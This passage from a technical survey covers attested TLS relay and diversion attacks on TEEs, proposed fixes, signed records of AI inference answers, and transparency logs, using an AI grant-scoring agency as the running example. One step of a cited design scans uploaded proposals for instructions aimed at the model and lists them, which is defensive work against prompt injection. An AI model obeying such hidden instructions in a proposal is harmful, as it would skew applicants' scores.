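An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. If two agencies use the same scoring product, an applicant to one could end up connected to the other. Sardar (2025) pointed out that the new destination may also be in the same data centre. The consequences are worst if an attacker has broken into one such TEE anywhere, because he can then divert everyone's connections to it. The obvious defence is to require an ordinary certificate for the agency's name as well as the evidence.

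That does not stop a relay attack, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while sending its data to another. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) started from a protocol that already resisted diversion and tested seven choices for the report data. All seven produce the evidence during the handshake. In the table, an early exporter is a value derived from the client's opening message, before the server has contributed anything. The list of users comes from their slides and from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft they have updated as vendors responded.

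| Value in the report data | Known users |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI, at first |
| Client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's AI after an update |
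| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

The property they wanted is simple to write down. If a client accepts evidence *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and the attested server produced *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then the two secrets must be the same:

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y

They tested this at three levels. At the lowest level, the secret is gˣʸ. At the middle level, it is the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake. At the highest level, it is the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the proposal. None of the seven reached the highest level.

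If the report data contains only a nonce, an attacker can pass the client's nonce to the real machine and return the evidence. If it contains the server's public key, an attacker with a copy of the matching private key can sign his own handshake and get the evidence from the real machine. Adding a nonce does not help, because he can forward that too. These attacks work because the server has to produce the evidence before the two sides have finished authenticating the connection.

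The researchers reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 it became CVE-2026-33697, which covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and says the attacker must first extract the temporary private key, either through physical access to the server or through attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. There was no patch at the time, but CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) later listed the affected range as ending before version 0.9.0.

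Another vendor, Privasys, acknowledged the flaw in July 2026 and published advisories on 3 September. The next day, it moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a critical flaw of the same general kind in older versions of Privasys's virtual machine software, including the GPU version. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that Contrast is safe from version 1.16.0 on, but the September draft by Sardar and colleagues lists it as still vulnerable, along with Meta's AI, the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features.

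### How much the attacks matter

Sakurai reads these results more narrowly. He argues that if attestation has shown two machines to be trustworthy, diverting a client from one to the other does harm only when the attacker can physically tamper with the second. And if the report data includes the server's key or certificate, a relay attack needs a stolen private key. Sakurai assumes that stealing the key requires physical access, so proof that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre would deal with both attacks. In his design, the data centre's owner provides that proof by signing a certificate for each chip.

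Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* makes the related point that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells a competing product, but it is right about this, because the attacks use genuine reports and leave the chip maker's signature intact.

Sakurai disagrees with Sardar and his co-authors mostly about how keys leak. Sakurai sets aside ordinary software bugs, because TEEs were never meant to fix them, and unknown flaws in the TEE's own trusted software, because those would defeat attestation anyway. Sardar and his co-authors include bugs among the ways keys leak, along with keys supplied from outside while the machine is running. Their draft also includes poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return values that were not random enough while signalling success (CVE-2025-62626), and software that relied on those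 values might have generated predictable keys. The draft does not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product, but the flaw shows that an attacker might obtain a key without going near the machine.

Sakurai's point about diversion also depends on what the measurement covers. Two machines with the same measurement can load different weights and rubrics after the measurement. An applicant whose connection was diverted to the wrong agency would get a score under the wrong rubric, and would notice only if she compared the model and rubric digests.

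The severity scores are weak evidence. Sardar and colleagues note that the vulnerability's score of 7.5 exceeds those of several hardware attacks on TEEs, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links. But the full rating in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) also lists local access and high attack complexity, and an attacker might use some of those lower-scoring hardware attacks to steal the key. Sakurai's assessment of the likelihood seems fair for designs that bind a key, but it does not apply to designs that bind only a nonce, where an attacker who can pose as the service does not need to steal an attested key.

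### Proposed repairs

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe what an attacker needs in order to read a request and still pass it to the real service, so that the client notices nothing. Let *T* be the ability to pass the client's identity check, usually with a stolen certificate key. Let *R* be access to a running TEE that the client would accept, used in a way that lets the attacker read the request. Let *B* be a copy of the secret that the attestation vouches for. Either combination is enough:

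T ∧ R ⇒ attack succeeds

T ∧ B ⇒ attack succeeds

In many designs, the certificate key is also the secret that the attestation covers. An attacker who steals this key has both *T* and *B* and can use them until someone replaces it.

Their system, TLSLatch, ties the report to a secret that exists for only one connection. It works alongside the existing TLS software:

1. The client sends its opening message. A gate on the client's computer holds back everything that follows.
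2. The server replies with its share, Y = gʸ. A program in the virtual machine confirms that a local connection produced *Y* and requests a report containing a digest of *Y*, the server's role and the type of key exchange.
3. The client computes the same digest from the *Y* that it received and checks the report.
4. If they match, the gate opens. If not, it discards the waiting data.

An attacker who substitutes his own share cannot get a report for it. If he forwards the real share, he cannot read the data he relays, because he cannot compute gˣʸ without *y*. Even if he steals *y*, he can read only that one connection.

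The proof assumes that *y* never leaves the TEE and that the virtual machine's operating system correctly identifies the local connection. It also requires the client to turn off TLS session resumption. TLSLatch does not protect against an attacker who controls a TEE that the client would accept. Sardar and colleagues hold that the report must include a secret shared by both sides, but TLSLatch uses *Y*, which is public. Gu and colleagues rely instead on the measured software to establish where *Y* came from. An earlier design used the shared secret but required changes to the TLS library.

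On processors from the Chinese maker Hygon, TLSLatch completed 1-kilobyte requests in 57% to 66% less time than a design that runs one TLS connection inside another. For 64-megabyte requests, it took 44% to 82% less time than Alibaba's method, which encrypts the data a second time. Neither comparison was with plain TLS.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) group is working on a standard. Its draft charter rules out changes to TLS and calls for fresh evidence on each connection. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. Under one proposal, the server sends its evidence after the handshake in an exported authenticator, an existing kind of message that proves an identity on an established connection. Both sides have the final keys by then, so the evidence can be tied to those keys. The group discussed this proposal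 in November 2025, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*.

A competing draft, IETF's *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026), keeps attestation inside the handshake. This is attractive because an application never receives a connection to an unattested server. Later versions add another attestation after the handshake for long connections. Sardar and colleagues reply that this later attestation could be enough on its own, so the one in the handshake only adds complexity. An older draft with a similar approach was withdrawn in July 2026.

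Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another option, which does not rely on TLS for secrecy. The client takes a public key from the attestation report and encrypts its data with it. A relay, or any gateway that handles the TLS connection for the cloud company, then receives only ciphertext. The key pair needs frequent replacement, because anyone who stole the private key could read everything that clients had encrypted with the public key.

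### A checklist for a verifier

This order suits a system that attests after the handshake. The applicant's software should send nothing confidential before step 11.

1. Obtain the vendors' root certificates and the agency's reference values from sources other than the machine. Decide in advance which firmware versions to accept.
2. Connect and check the ordinary TLS certificate for the agency's name.
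3. Generate a new random nonce and send it.
4. Check the certificate chain to the processor's vendor, including revocations, and then the signature on the report. The other fields mean nothing until this succeeds.
5. Recompute the report data from the nonce and the current connection, and require an exact match. Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026 that its software could accept AMD reports in which this field was empty.
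6. Confirm that debugging is off and that the other policy settings are as expected.
7. Compare the firmware's security versions with the vendor's current list.
8. Compare the launch measurement, the later measurements and the container policy with the reference values. If there is an event log, recompute the registers from it first.
9. Repeat the certificate, nonce, firmware and configuration checks for every GPU, and confirm that its report belongs to this virtual machine.
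10. If the agency or its cloud company publishes a list of its processors, look up the chip identifier.
11. Release the proposal over the same connection. If the connection breaks or the machine restarts, begin again at step 2.
12. Keep the reports, nonces, certificates, firmware lists and reference values, so that someone else can repeat the checks if the applicant contests the score.

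## Signing each answer as it is issued

The applicant's software uses an attestation report to identify the program at the other end of a connection. After the connection closes, the applicant has only the answer, a number, and nobody can later tell from the number whether that program produced it. The program therefore has to sign each answer with a key that nobody else can use.

As in RA-TLS, the program creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a digest of the public key in the report data. But it uses the private key to sign a record of every answer instead of a TLS handshake. The evidence then consists of two linked signatures:

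Hardware key signs (m, H(pk))

Private key matching pk signs (answer record)

Here *m* is the measurement and *pk* is the program's public key. The first signature ties the key to software with measurement *m*, and the second ties the record to the key. To conclude that the answer came from that software, the verifier must also confirm from the source code that the program never exports the private key and signs only answers it produced itself.

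Tsyrulnikov specifies how to make the link on Intel TDX. The program fills the 64 bytes of report data with a SHA-512 digest of several values, including the signing key, the key for the encrypted connection and a nonce. It must use the signing key only for answer records, because a signature made for another protocol might otherwise pass for one.

The verifier must check that the key in the report is the one that signed the record. Tsyrulnikov describes an attack on verifiers who skip this step. The attacker steals a signing key from a running program, obtains a fresh report from another machine, and puts that report's digest in new records. The signature is valid and the digest belongs to a genuine report, but the report contains a different key.

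### The grant evaluation, field by field

Bicakci applies this method to grant proposals. The system handles each proposal as follows:

1. A program outside the TEE hashes the uploaded file. It strips metadata, comments, hidden layers and other invisible content, then hashes the remaining text. It also looks for instructions aimed at the model and lists them in a sanitization report.
2. The TEE starts with the approved model, rubric and prompt template, and the hardware signs an attestation report.
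3. The program in the TEE receives the cleaned text and compares its digest with the one logged in step 1.
4. It joins the system prompt, the rubric, a separator and the cleaned text, and hashes the result. This is the full model input.
5. The model returns scores, written justifications, an uncertainty estimate and a list of weaknesses for the panel to examine. The program hashes this output.
6. The program obtains a timestamp, puts everything in a packet and signs it.

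In Bicakci's notation, the packet E and the signed bundle B are

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

B = E ‖ Sign_TEE(E)

The agency gives the applicant B. She can check some fields herself, but others require help.

| Field | Contents | What the applicant can check |
|---|---|---|
| H_orig | Digest of the uploaded file | She hashes her own copy and compares |
| H_can | Digest of the cleaned text | She runs the cleaning program on her file, if the agency has published it |
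| H_I | Digest of the full model input | Nothing by herself, because the rubric is secret; an auditor with the rubric can rebuild the input |
| O and H_O | The output and its digest | She compares the score with the one the panel saw, and hashes the output |
| M | Measurement | She compares it with the published reference value |
| A | Attestation report | She checks the hardware's signature and looks for the signing key |
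| τ | Timestamp | She checks the authority's signature and compares the time with the funding timetable |
| Sign_TEE(E) | Signature on the packet | She verifies it with the key from the report |

Suppose the agency's converter drops the last ten pages of her PDF. H_orig still matches her file, because the program computed it before the conversion. The TEE receives 30 pages instead of 40, and its digest check against the log passes because the log entry also describes 30 pages. The model scores the shortened proposal and the program signs a valid packet.

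Bicakci lists five checks for a verifier: the hardware's signature, the measurement, the output digest, the digest of the original file and the timestamp. All five succeed here. He writes elsewhere that an auditor can confirm that the cleaning followed the rules, and that check would find the missing pages. The applicant could run that check herself if the agency published the cleaning program, but publishing it would also help people hide instructions from the program. The agency could instead run the cleaning inside the TEE, so that the measurement covers it. A malicious PDF could then attack a complicated file parser in the same protected memory as the signing key, so it would be safer to run the cleaning in a separate TEE.

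The five checks also omit the signature on the packet. If an official changed 72 to 62 and recomputed H_O, the packet would still pass the output check, and only the signature would expose the change. The signature can do this only if the attestation report includes the key. Bicakci says the report certifies the key, but his formula for the report contains only the measurement, a nonce and a time, so an implementer has to add the key's digest.

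Two smaller gaps are easy to close. The bundle is supposed to include the sanitization report, but E has no field for it, so the agency should add the report's digest to E. The program also obtains τ before signing, so τ cannot show when the program signed, and B needs its own timestamp or log entry.

The human panel makes the final funding decision, which the agency records separately. The panel's software should therefore verify B before displaying the score. Otherwise someone could alter the score on its way to the panel without changing the signed record.

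### Four specifications compared

Four specifications from 2026 define answer records for more general use. They differ mainly in who signs and what the signature covers.

Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is the closest to Bicakci's design. A program in a TEE signs digests of the request, the response, the model and the attestation report, along with the measurements, the time and other details. Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how far someone else can confirm them. The applicant can recompute the request digest from her own copy of the request. The measurements become evidence only after a verifier compares them with the hardware's report. The only evidence for the model's name, the running time and the label "production" is what the program itself recorded.

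AIR currently covers only Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and only the main processor. Tsyrulnikov's company has issued records on a Google machine with an NVIDIA H100, but they contain no evidence about the GPU. The company's software fully checks the key and measurements only on Nitro. On TDX, the record cites a report from when the machine started, but a different report attests to the signing key. Under Tsyrulnikov's own rules, such a record does not prove that the answer came from a TEE.

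Chueayen's format for recording allowed and blocked requests needs no TEE, so any company with a key can issue the records. They list the policies applied, which could help an applicant whose proposal a filter had blocked. But they contain no digest of the output, so they could not show whether the model had given her 62.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) adds a signature to the messages that AI services already exchange with their customers. The signer can be the model provider, a gateway in front of it or a program in a TEE. The signature ties the request, as the customer sent it, to the complete answer. It does not show which weights produced the answer or rule out hidden prompts.

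AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) is for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as databases and email. Its example record includes the model's name and digests of the model's weights, the policy in force and the tool calls. The record also lists the hardware platform, the measurement, the sensitivity of the data and a verifier's judgement of the evidence.

| Specification | Signer | Main contents | Missing evidence |
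|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Program in a TEE | Request, response, model digest, measurements | State of the GPU |
| Chueayen's draft | Any issuer | Request, decision to allow or block, policies | Output, and which model ran |
| AEX | Provider, gateway or TEE | Request, output, declared rewriting | Weights and hidden prompts |
| TRACE | Program in a TEE | Policy, data class, tool calls, platform | Whether the tools answered correctly |

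None of these is a finished standard. AIR and Chueayen's format are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, and no IETF working group has adopted either. Tsyrulnikov published revision 02 of AIR on 5 July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027. Revision 02 of Chueayen's draft dates from August and expires on 9 February 2027. AIR may also require a patent licence, because *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR related to draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt* (2026) lists him as the patent holder or applicant. AEX is a research proposal with a prototype.

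TRACE has the most industry support. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts include automated installations and are a poor measure of use. The first announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had since removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

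### Streamed answers and rewritten prompts

Many AI services send an answer in small pieces, or chunks, while the model is still writing. A signature on each chunk would not reveal that someone had removed or reordered chunks, and a signature on the whole answer arrives only at the end. Guan links the chunks in a hash chain:

H_i = SHA-256(tag ‖ i ‖ C_i)

chain_0 = SHA-256(tag ‖ r ‖ e)

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

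C_i is the *i*-th chunk, *r* is the digest of the original request, and *e* is the digest of the request after any declared rewriting, so *e* equals *r* if there was none. The tags are fixed labels that prevent one kind of digest from being mistaken for another. The signer signs the last value of the chain, which depends on the request and on the content, order and number of the chunks.

The signer can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, while the answer is being issued. Suppose an evaluation begins with praise for the research question and ends with a large deduction for the budget. If the connection breaks in the middle, the applicant's software needs at least one checkpoint to confirm any of the text. It can then confirm everything up to the last checkpoint and warn her that the answer is incomplete.

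The cryptography adds little delay. In 100 runs on one computer with a simulated model provider, the median time to verify an answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Guan did not test a commercial service.

Rewriting requests causes more trouble than streaming. Requests often reach the model through middleware, which is software that adds default settings, inserts safety instructions or removes sensitive text. If the record contains a digest of the rewritten request, the customer cannot match it to what she sent, but a digest of the original doesn't describe what the model received.

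Guan proposes recording both. Each trusted intermediary signs a statement linking the digest of the request it received to the digest of the one it passed on. The statements must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the final one. A similar chain can cover changes to the output, but the signer may not then use checkpoints, because a checkpoint describes the original text, not the rewritten one.

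The customer can also require the signature to cover the whole request, everything except the fields she names, or only the fields she names. In the last case, the digest also covers the absence of any named field that she left out. If she names the sampling setting "temperature" but does not set it, a gateway cannot add a value unnoticed.

The chain shows who changed a request, but not what they changed or whether the change was reasonable. An intermediary could cut ten pages from a proposal and sign an honest statement that it had changed the text. The applicant would at least know whom to ask for both versions.

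Differences in formatting can look like tampering. Two programs may write the same request with its fields in different orders, or write "é" as a code instead of a letter, and get different digests. Guan and Chueayen both fix the format before hashing, but they treat some numbers differently. The agency therefore needs to keep the exact bytes it hashed and say which rules it followed.

### Agents that call tools

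Suppose the agency replaces its single model call with an agent that looks up the applicant's publications and earlier grants before scoring. Scoring one proposal might then take dozens of tool calls, and a digest of the final answer would not cover any of them.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes TRACE's reference implementation, a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs in a TEE and measures its code, configuration and policy before accepting any calls. For each call, it decides whether to allow it, block it or remove part of the content, and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, it signs a record containing the ends of the chain, the number of calls and an entry for each call with the tool's name, the class of data and the decision.

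The default is one record per session, but the operator can choose one per call. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, argues that per-call evidence suits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the agent uses to reach its tools. Since a July 2026 update, any server can handle any MCP request, so there may be no single component that sees the whole session. If a grant is contested, per-call records would also let the agency disclose one disputed lookup without the rest of the session.

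Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, acknowledges that the gateway's evidence covers which tools the agent called and how the policy treated each call, but not the server that runs the tool. If the publications database confused the applicant with someone of the same name, the record would still correctly show an approved call to an approved database. Calls that bypass the gateway are not recorded.

The verifier also has to check the enforcement mode. In advisory mode, the gateway records that a call breaks the policy but still lets it through. The gateway can also run on an ordinary laptop without a TEE, where it signs its records without hardware evidence. Both modes are useful for testing, but a verifier who checks only the signature might mistake a signed record for proof that the policy was enforced.

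A reviewer would need more than tool calls to understand why an agent chose a score. TRACE does not record a model's chain of thought, according to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026). *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signing whole sessions, including messages, reasoning traces and system events. This fuller record would help an appeal panel, but it could contain unpublished research and the secret rubric, so the agency would need to restrict who could read it.

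### Key lifetime and later compromise

An applicant might appeal after six months, and an auditor might review the same funding round after ten years. Chueayen's format has no rules for replacing or revoking a key, so a key stolen in 2030 would cast doubt on the agency's records from 2026.

Bicakci limits the damage by creating a new key for each TEE session. The key disappears when the session ends, so a thief has to steal it while the program is running. A thief who succeeds could still sign backdated records after the session, because the attestation report remains valid evidence of the key's origin. The agency should therefore log every record promptly and publish when each session ended. A verifier can then reject any record logged after that time.

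Using a separate key for each proposal would limit the damage from a stolen key to one score, but it would require an extra attestation report each time. It would also protect privacy because, as Tsyrulnikov points out, a shared key lets anyone who sees several records link them to the same program.

The timestamp in a record is weak evidence even when a TEE signs it. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the program takes the time from the host computer, whose operator could set the clock back. The applicant can confirm that the record is fresh by supplying a nonce, but this doesn't help an auditor who did not see her choose it.

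Old records also become useless if nobody can find the keys. In AEX, signers publish their public keys on their own websites, and Guan recommends keeping old keys available for as long as the records may need checking. The applicant should store the public key, the attestation report and the certificates with her copy of the record rather than depend on signers to do this.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, which AIR, AEX and Chueayen's format all use. This threatens records that an agency keeps for decades. TII (2026) is contributing post-quantum protection to TRACE so that records remain trustworthy for their whole retention period, but the example record for version 0.1 still contains an ordinary elliptic-curve key. An agency can protect its existing records by having a timestamp authority sign their digests with a post-quantum algorithm before such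 a computer exists. The timestamps should also cover stored attestation reports, because processors sign those with vulnerable algorithms too.

### Valid records that mislead

A record can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead the applicant. The simplest case is an unbound system prompt. Suppose the agency's program hashes the proposal as it arrives, then adds an instruction to mark first-time applicants strictly. The digest of the request matches her copy and the digest of the response matches the score, but neither reveals the instruction. AIR permits this because it lets the program define the request as the text it received rather than the text it gave the model. Bicakci's H_I exposes the added instruction, provided that an auditor rebuilds the full input from the approved prompt and rubric. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version include separate digests for the user's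 text, the system prompt and any retrieved documents.

Another problem arises when the signer is outside the TEE. An agency might run the model in a TEE but let an ordinary web server collect and sign the answers. The attestation report is genuine and describes the right model program, but the web server can still change 72 to 62 before signing, and its signature will be valid. The applicant can detect this arrangement because the report doesn't contain the web server's key.

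Moving only the key into the TEE does not help. If the protected program signs any digest that the web server sends it, the key in the report matches, but the server can still alter the score. Nothing in the record distinguishes this program from one that runs the model itself. To tell them apart, the applicant would have to read the source code behind the measurement or rely on someone who has.

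Optional fields cause a subtler failure on Intel TDX. AIR requires the launch measurement and the first two of the four later registers. The other two are optional, although they often hold the digests of the container and the application. A record that omits them can match the hardware's report in every field it contains without showing which program scored the proposal. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells verifiers to decide in advance which registers they need and to reject any record that lacks one.

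A digest can also describe something the signer never saw. TRACE's example record gives a weights digest for a commercial Claude model from Anthropic. A gateway between an agent and its tools has no access to those weights, so it would have to copy the digest from someone else's statement. Its signature would then show only that the gateway had passed on the claim, and the applicant would still need evidence from whoever ran the model.

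## Recording answers in an append-only public log

An agency that keeps its signed answer records private can replace one and show the review panel only the new version. Website certificates used to have a similar weakness. A certificate authority, which vouches that a public key belongs to a domain, could sign a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. An attack in 2011 showed how harmful this could be, and the remedy became the model for later transparency logs.

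### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates browsers worldwide accepted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the attack on it. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the damage.

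DigiNotar had missed a certificate covering every Google subdomain, which someone posted online on 28 August. By then, attackers had been using it for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, and had probably intercepted their traffic to Google.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar had kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries in a log file did not prove that nothing had happened. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. One of its revoked root certificates supported Dutch government services, and Laurie recalls in *Certificate Transparency* that without it people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

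*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, November 2011) proposed a way to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. In the resulting system, Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs run by other organisations. Browsers reject certificates that lack signed evidence from a log, and domain owners search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

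An attacker with a false certificate must now either log it, where the domain's owner can find it, or have browsers reject it. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate soon after it was issued, and the intruder could not have used DigiNotar's servers to erase the entry. The log would not have stopped the intruder from creating the certificate, though. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states that logs only let interested parties detect false certificates. Someone still has to check the log and get the certificate revoked.

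### The Merkle tree

The simplest way to check that a log has only grown is to download all of it regularly and compare it with the previous copy. A Merkle tree allows the same check with far less data. RFC 9162 (Laurie et al.) includes an example with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. Suppose the applicant's answer record is entry 3.

The log first hashes each entry. It then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

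a = H(0x00 ‖ entry 0), and likewise b, c, d, e, f and j for entries 1 to 6

g = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d), i = H(0x01 ‖ e ‖ f)

k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h), l = H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j)

root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

The hash of entry 6 has no partner at the first level, so it moves up unchanged and is paired with *i*. The first byte of each hash input shows whether it is an entry (0x00) or a pair of hashes (0x01). Without this byte, someone could present the pair *a* ‖ *b* as an entry, and two different lists would have the same root.

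Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called a checkpoint and is unrelated to the checkpoints Guan uses for streamed answers.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the log sends the applicant the hashes *c*, *g* and *l*. Her software then does the following:

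1. It hashes her own copy of the record to get *d*.
2. It combines *c* and *d* to get *h*.
3. It combines *g* and *h* to get *k*.
4. It combines *k* and *l* and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The entry's number and the size of the tree determine which side each supplied hash goes on. If the roots match, the record is in the tree. To fool her, the operator would need to find two different inputs with the same hash. She does not see any other applicant's record.

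A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose that an auditor saved the checkpoint when the log had three entries. To connect it to the checkpoint for seven entries, the log sends *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The auditor computes both roots:

old root = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c)

new root = H(0x01 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)) ‖ l)

Both calculations use the same *g* and *c*, which represent entries 0, 1 and 2. If the operator had altered entry 1 in the meantime, *g* would have changed, so no single value of *g* could produce both signed roots.

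These proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The number of hashes is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries (Cox, 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*). For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Under the bound in RFC 9162, a consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 31 hashes.

### A promise to include and a proof of inclusion

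Certificate logs normally return a signed promise to add a submitted certificate within a fixed period. Under Google Chrome's policy, that period is 24 hours, according to Cloudflare, which runs such logs.

Laurie explains that the designers originally wanted the log to return an inclusion proof. To do that, the log must first give the certificate a position in the tree, and all copies of the log in different data centres must agree on that position. During an outage, reaching agreement could take hours or days, and the certificate authorities would not wait that long. Signing a promise takes less than a millisecond, although the log must store the certificate safely before it signs.

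An applicant who has only a signed promise must return after the deadline and ask for an inclusion proof. If the log cannot provide one, the promise is evidence of the failure, but her record is still missing. If she waits five years to ask, the log may have closed. A funding agency can wait much longer than a certificate authority, so it should get an inclusion proof before the panel uses the score.

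A log receipt with an inclusion proof shows that the operator signed a root covering this exact record. Anyone with the log's public key can check the receipt offline. The receipt does not show that everyone else sees the same log, and verifying that requires independent witnesses.

A record's position in the log is also weak evidence of when it was signed relative to other records. In SCITT, an architecture for logs of signed statements, Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may not be in the order in which their issuers signed them, unless the log's rules guarantee it. Without that guarantee, if the log contains both a 72 and a 62 for the same proposal, a reader can't tell from their positions alone which the agency signed first.

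### Signed statements and registration rules in SCITT

The IETF published SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It generalises Certificate Transparency to any signed statement, although its examples all come from software supply chains.

An issuer signs a statement whose header names the issuer and the subject, meaning what the statement is about. In the funding case, the issuer is the agency, the subject could be a code for the proposal, and the content is the answer record or its digest. The log checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which determines what it accepts. It then adds the statement to its tree and returns a receipt. Unlike a certificate log, it must add the statement before issuing the receipt.

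Certificate logs accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority, partly to keep out spam. A SCITT log can set stricter rules and may check the content of a statement. A log for funding decisions could, for example, reject any record whose signing key does not appear in a valid attestation report with an approved measurement. This would keep out scores that a web server signed outside the TEE.

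The operator has to record the policy itself in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. If the operator relaxed the rules, even briefly, an auditor would find either a new policy in the log or a record that violates the old policy.

An issuer can register the same statement with several logs and attach all the receipts. Laurie described a plan for Certificate Transparency to require at least two logs for each certificate, and five for certificates valid for more than 39 months. Browsers stop trusting a log that misbehaves, so relying on only one is risky. Using several also means that an attacker who wants to hide a certificate would have to control every log involved. An agency that keeps records for ten years has the same reasons to use more than one log.

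A second log also helps if someone steals the first log's signing key, since the thief could issue receipts for records that were never in the log. SCITT allows the operator to return to the last state before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. Any legitimate record added after that point must be registered again, which is possible only if someone kept a copy.

### False records and corrections

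A log preserves false records as well as true ones. If an official changes a score from 72 to 62 before the agency signs the record, the log accepts the record and every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds. A registration policy that requires attestation makes this harder, but the log still cannot verify that the attested program loaded the right rubric.

The entry still helps the applicant if an expert later runs the same proposal through the escrowed model and gets 72, because the agency cannot then claim that it had recorded 72 all along.

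The agency also cannot erase an honest mistake. To correct one under SCITT, it adds a new statement with the same issuer and subject, and the original stays in the log. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a system that logs what AI agents do, follows the same rule for approvals given after the fact. Anyone who relies on an old record should search for later statements about the same proposal, because an inclusion proof for the score of 62 remains valid even if the agency has since withdrawn that score.

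### Where to record AI answers

In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the agency records the approved configuration in a transparency log when it adopts its policy, and later writes each signed bundle to a second transparency log. Bicakci does not say who should run the second log or whether it should be public. The agency has several options, which differ in how soon a record becomes permanent and how much outsiders can see.

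One option is to add an entry for each answer to an existing public log. Sigstore built its log, Rekor, for software signatures, but it accepts the digest of any signed file, so it could hold answer records. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version collects submissions into batches and returns an inclusion proof after a few seconds. This delay is negligible for a grant, but a user would notice it in a chat.

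Rekor v2 no longer returns a signed time, so the agency needs a separate timestamp authority. It also has no search by digest, and Sigstore advises users to store the inclusion proof with the signed file. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that a new log starts each year and the old one becomes a frozen archive, so the applicant should also keep the name and public key of the log that was current when the agency scored her proposal.

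A service that gives millions of answers a day might prefer to log one entry per batch. It builds a Merkle tree from the records of an hour or a day and logs only the root. The applicant then needs two proofs, one from her record to the batch root and another from the batch root to the log's root. For a batch of 4,000 records in a log of a billion entries, the two proofs together contain about 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes.

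Racioppi combines batches with a hash chain of records, similar to Guan's chain of chunks. With a chain alone, the agency would have to supply every later record to show that the applicant's record led to the latest value. Racioppi therefore also computes a Merkle root for each batch and has an outside authority timestamp it. He has published no measurements yet.

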